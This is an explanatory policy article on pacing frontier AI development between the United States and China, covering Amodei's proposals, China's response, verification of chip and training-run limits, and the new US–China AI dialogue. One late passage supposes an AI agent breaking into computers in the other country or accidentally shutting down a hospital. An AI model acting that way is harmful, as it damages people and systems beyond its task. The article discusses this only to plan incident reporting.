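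He proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, as some banking supervisors do in banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

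Bauschard says Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. Amodei would protect that lead with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct".

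The American lead may be too short for the safety research Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Most estimates put the lead in frontier models at three to seven months, so using all of it would add less than a year.

The United States would keep more of its lead if an American slowdown also slowed China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects this to happen, because the American models that Chinese companies exploit would be less capable. If American companies took an extra 12 months over their next models and Chinese companies, with less to copy, took an extra eight, a six-month lead would shrink to two months instead of disappearing. *America First*, an essay that makes a similar suggestion, acknowledges that the idea is speculative.

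In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined possible American legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still opposed a pause and wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

### Why China might refuse

An agreement to slow AI development equally would not produce parity. Suppose China is six months behind and AI doubles in capability every four months, so the best American model is about 2.8 times as capable as the best Chinese one. If both countries halve their pace, each doubling takes eight months. China is then a year behind, and the American model is still 2.8 times as capable. To reach parity, the United States would have to stop and wait while China caught up.

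In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that pacing is a way of holding the country back.

Amodei's language may also make an agreement harder to reach. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser called it unrealistic to label China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The adviser also cited a study that found describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats.

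Beijing's first response was hostile. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

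The foreign ministry was much warmer about talks between governments. Two weeks later, its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He wanted the dialogue to be based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. None of this committed China to slowing down. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

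### Why leaders rarely sign away a lead

Pimpale points out that the leading country has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the trailing one. He thinks arms control has worked only when it placed similar burdens on both sides. SALT fits this account because the United States had already lost its lead in launchers and kept its lead in warheads, so it gave up very little that it could have kept cheaply.

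The risk of a shared disaster might persuade the country ahead in an AI race to agree to parity. In an invented example, dominating the rival scores 100, being dominated scores −100 and agreed parity scores 0. A country with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 70 − 30 = 40 from racing, so it refuses parity. Its rival expects −40, so it would sign. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster worth −1,000 to both, the leading country's expected score falls to (0.95 × 40) − (0.05 × 1,000) = −12, so it should sign too.

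Washington and Beijing would both have to believe in the disaster. Many of the people building the technology do, but the two governments currently disagree with them. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal as firmly as Beijing did. Uncertainty about who will win might also help, since a leader with only an even chance of winning would expect no gain from racing. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the opposite effect in China. He argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

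*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats restraint between countries as harder than domestic regulation, and adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. The SALT negotiations began only seven years after the Cuban missile crisis showed both governments how a nuclear war might start.

### What an agreement could limit

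An agreement might limit computing power, particular training runs or military uses of AI. Leicht and Singer report that American companies have not even agreed on what paced research would mean, and that the science of verifying it is "nascent".

Each country could limit its computing power by accepting a ceiling on the number of advanced chips it owns. Factories would record every chip's serial number, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. They would not need to check every chip. If a state had secretly moved 500 chips out of a declared site of 10,000, an inspector who checked 100 serial numbers at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved only 100, the chance would be about 64 per cent.

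Such checks would not cover chips that a state had never declared. Inspectors would have to look for those through factory records, satellite images and electricity use, and they might miss a small site. States would also have to lower the ceiling regularly, because developers keep getting more capability from each chip.

**Training runs.** A treaty could instead limit the computation used to train any one model, leaving countries free to run existing models on as many chips as they liked. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they were working on. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the saved copies.

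A developer might break a large run into pieces, train on undeclared chips or distil somebody else's model. Embedded evaluators would make some of this harder, because they could read internal messages and question staff. But evaluators with that access would also learn a rival's methods, the kind of information Anthropic considered too sensitive to publish in METR's report. The evaluators would probably have to come from an organisation that both countries trusted, and no such organisation exists yet.

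A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to check. Anthropic itself estimates how much of its research Claude does, and a company trying to stay under a limit could easily describe the same work differently. Chinese models may also become harder for outsiders to test. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, as the United States already restricts some of its own.

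Biden and Xi pledged in 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but inspectors could not verify that either side was complying. Software inside a command bunker can't be seen from outside, and an officer who approves everything the computer recommends still counts as a human in control. Inspectors could not verify a ban on autonomous drones either, because a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous.

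Large military equipment is much easier to count. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations and missile interceptors, which an AI leader would need to threaten its rival's nuclear forces. Other countries can watch these going into orbit. A state could still call a military radar satellite a civilian one, or keep interceptors on the ground and launch them in a crisis. But launching thousands would take time and attract attention.

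Limits of this kind would preserve mutual vulnerability without requiring equality in AI. The United States could keep its lead in frontier models, and China could worry less about a first strike. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked in much the same way. But the United States withdrew from it in 2002, and a new treaty would require it to give up much of Golden Dome.

### The US–China dialogue

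The talks the United States and China have started are about accidents and misuse, not parity. The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, as Guo confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the talks would go better if the two sides discussed chip exports in separate meetings.

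Negotiators discussed AI again in September, alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents and talks that the Americans call the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The American government said the talks would begin in November.

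Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and then both would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

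McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Others want more from the talks. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using them to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would start with dangers that threaten both countries whoever builds the better AI, such as engineered diseases and accidental nuclear escalation. Bishop drafted it with help from OpenAI's Astra model.

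In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the dialogue was now established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. According to Sputnik, he did not say whether the session due that month had taken place. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion of the next steps, to be held on 23 November.

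Neither government has proposed limits on chips, models or AI weapons as part of these talks. Washington and Moscow opened their own hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their missiles.
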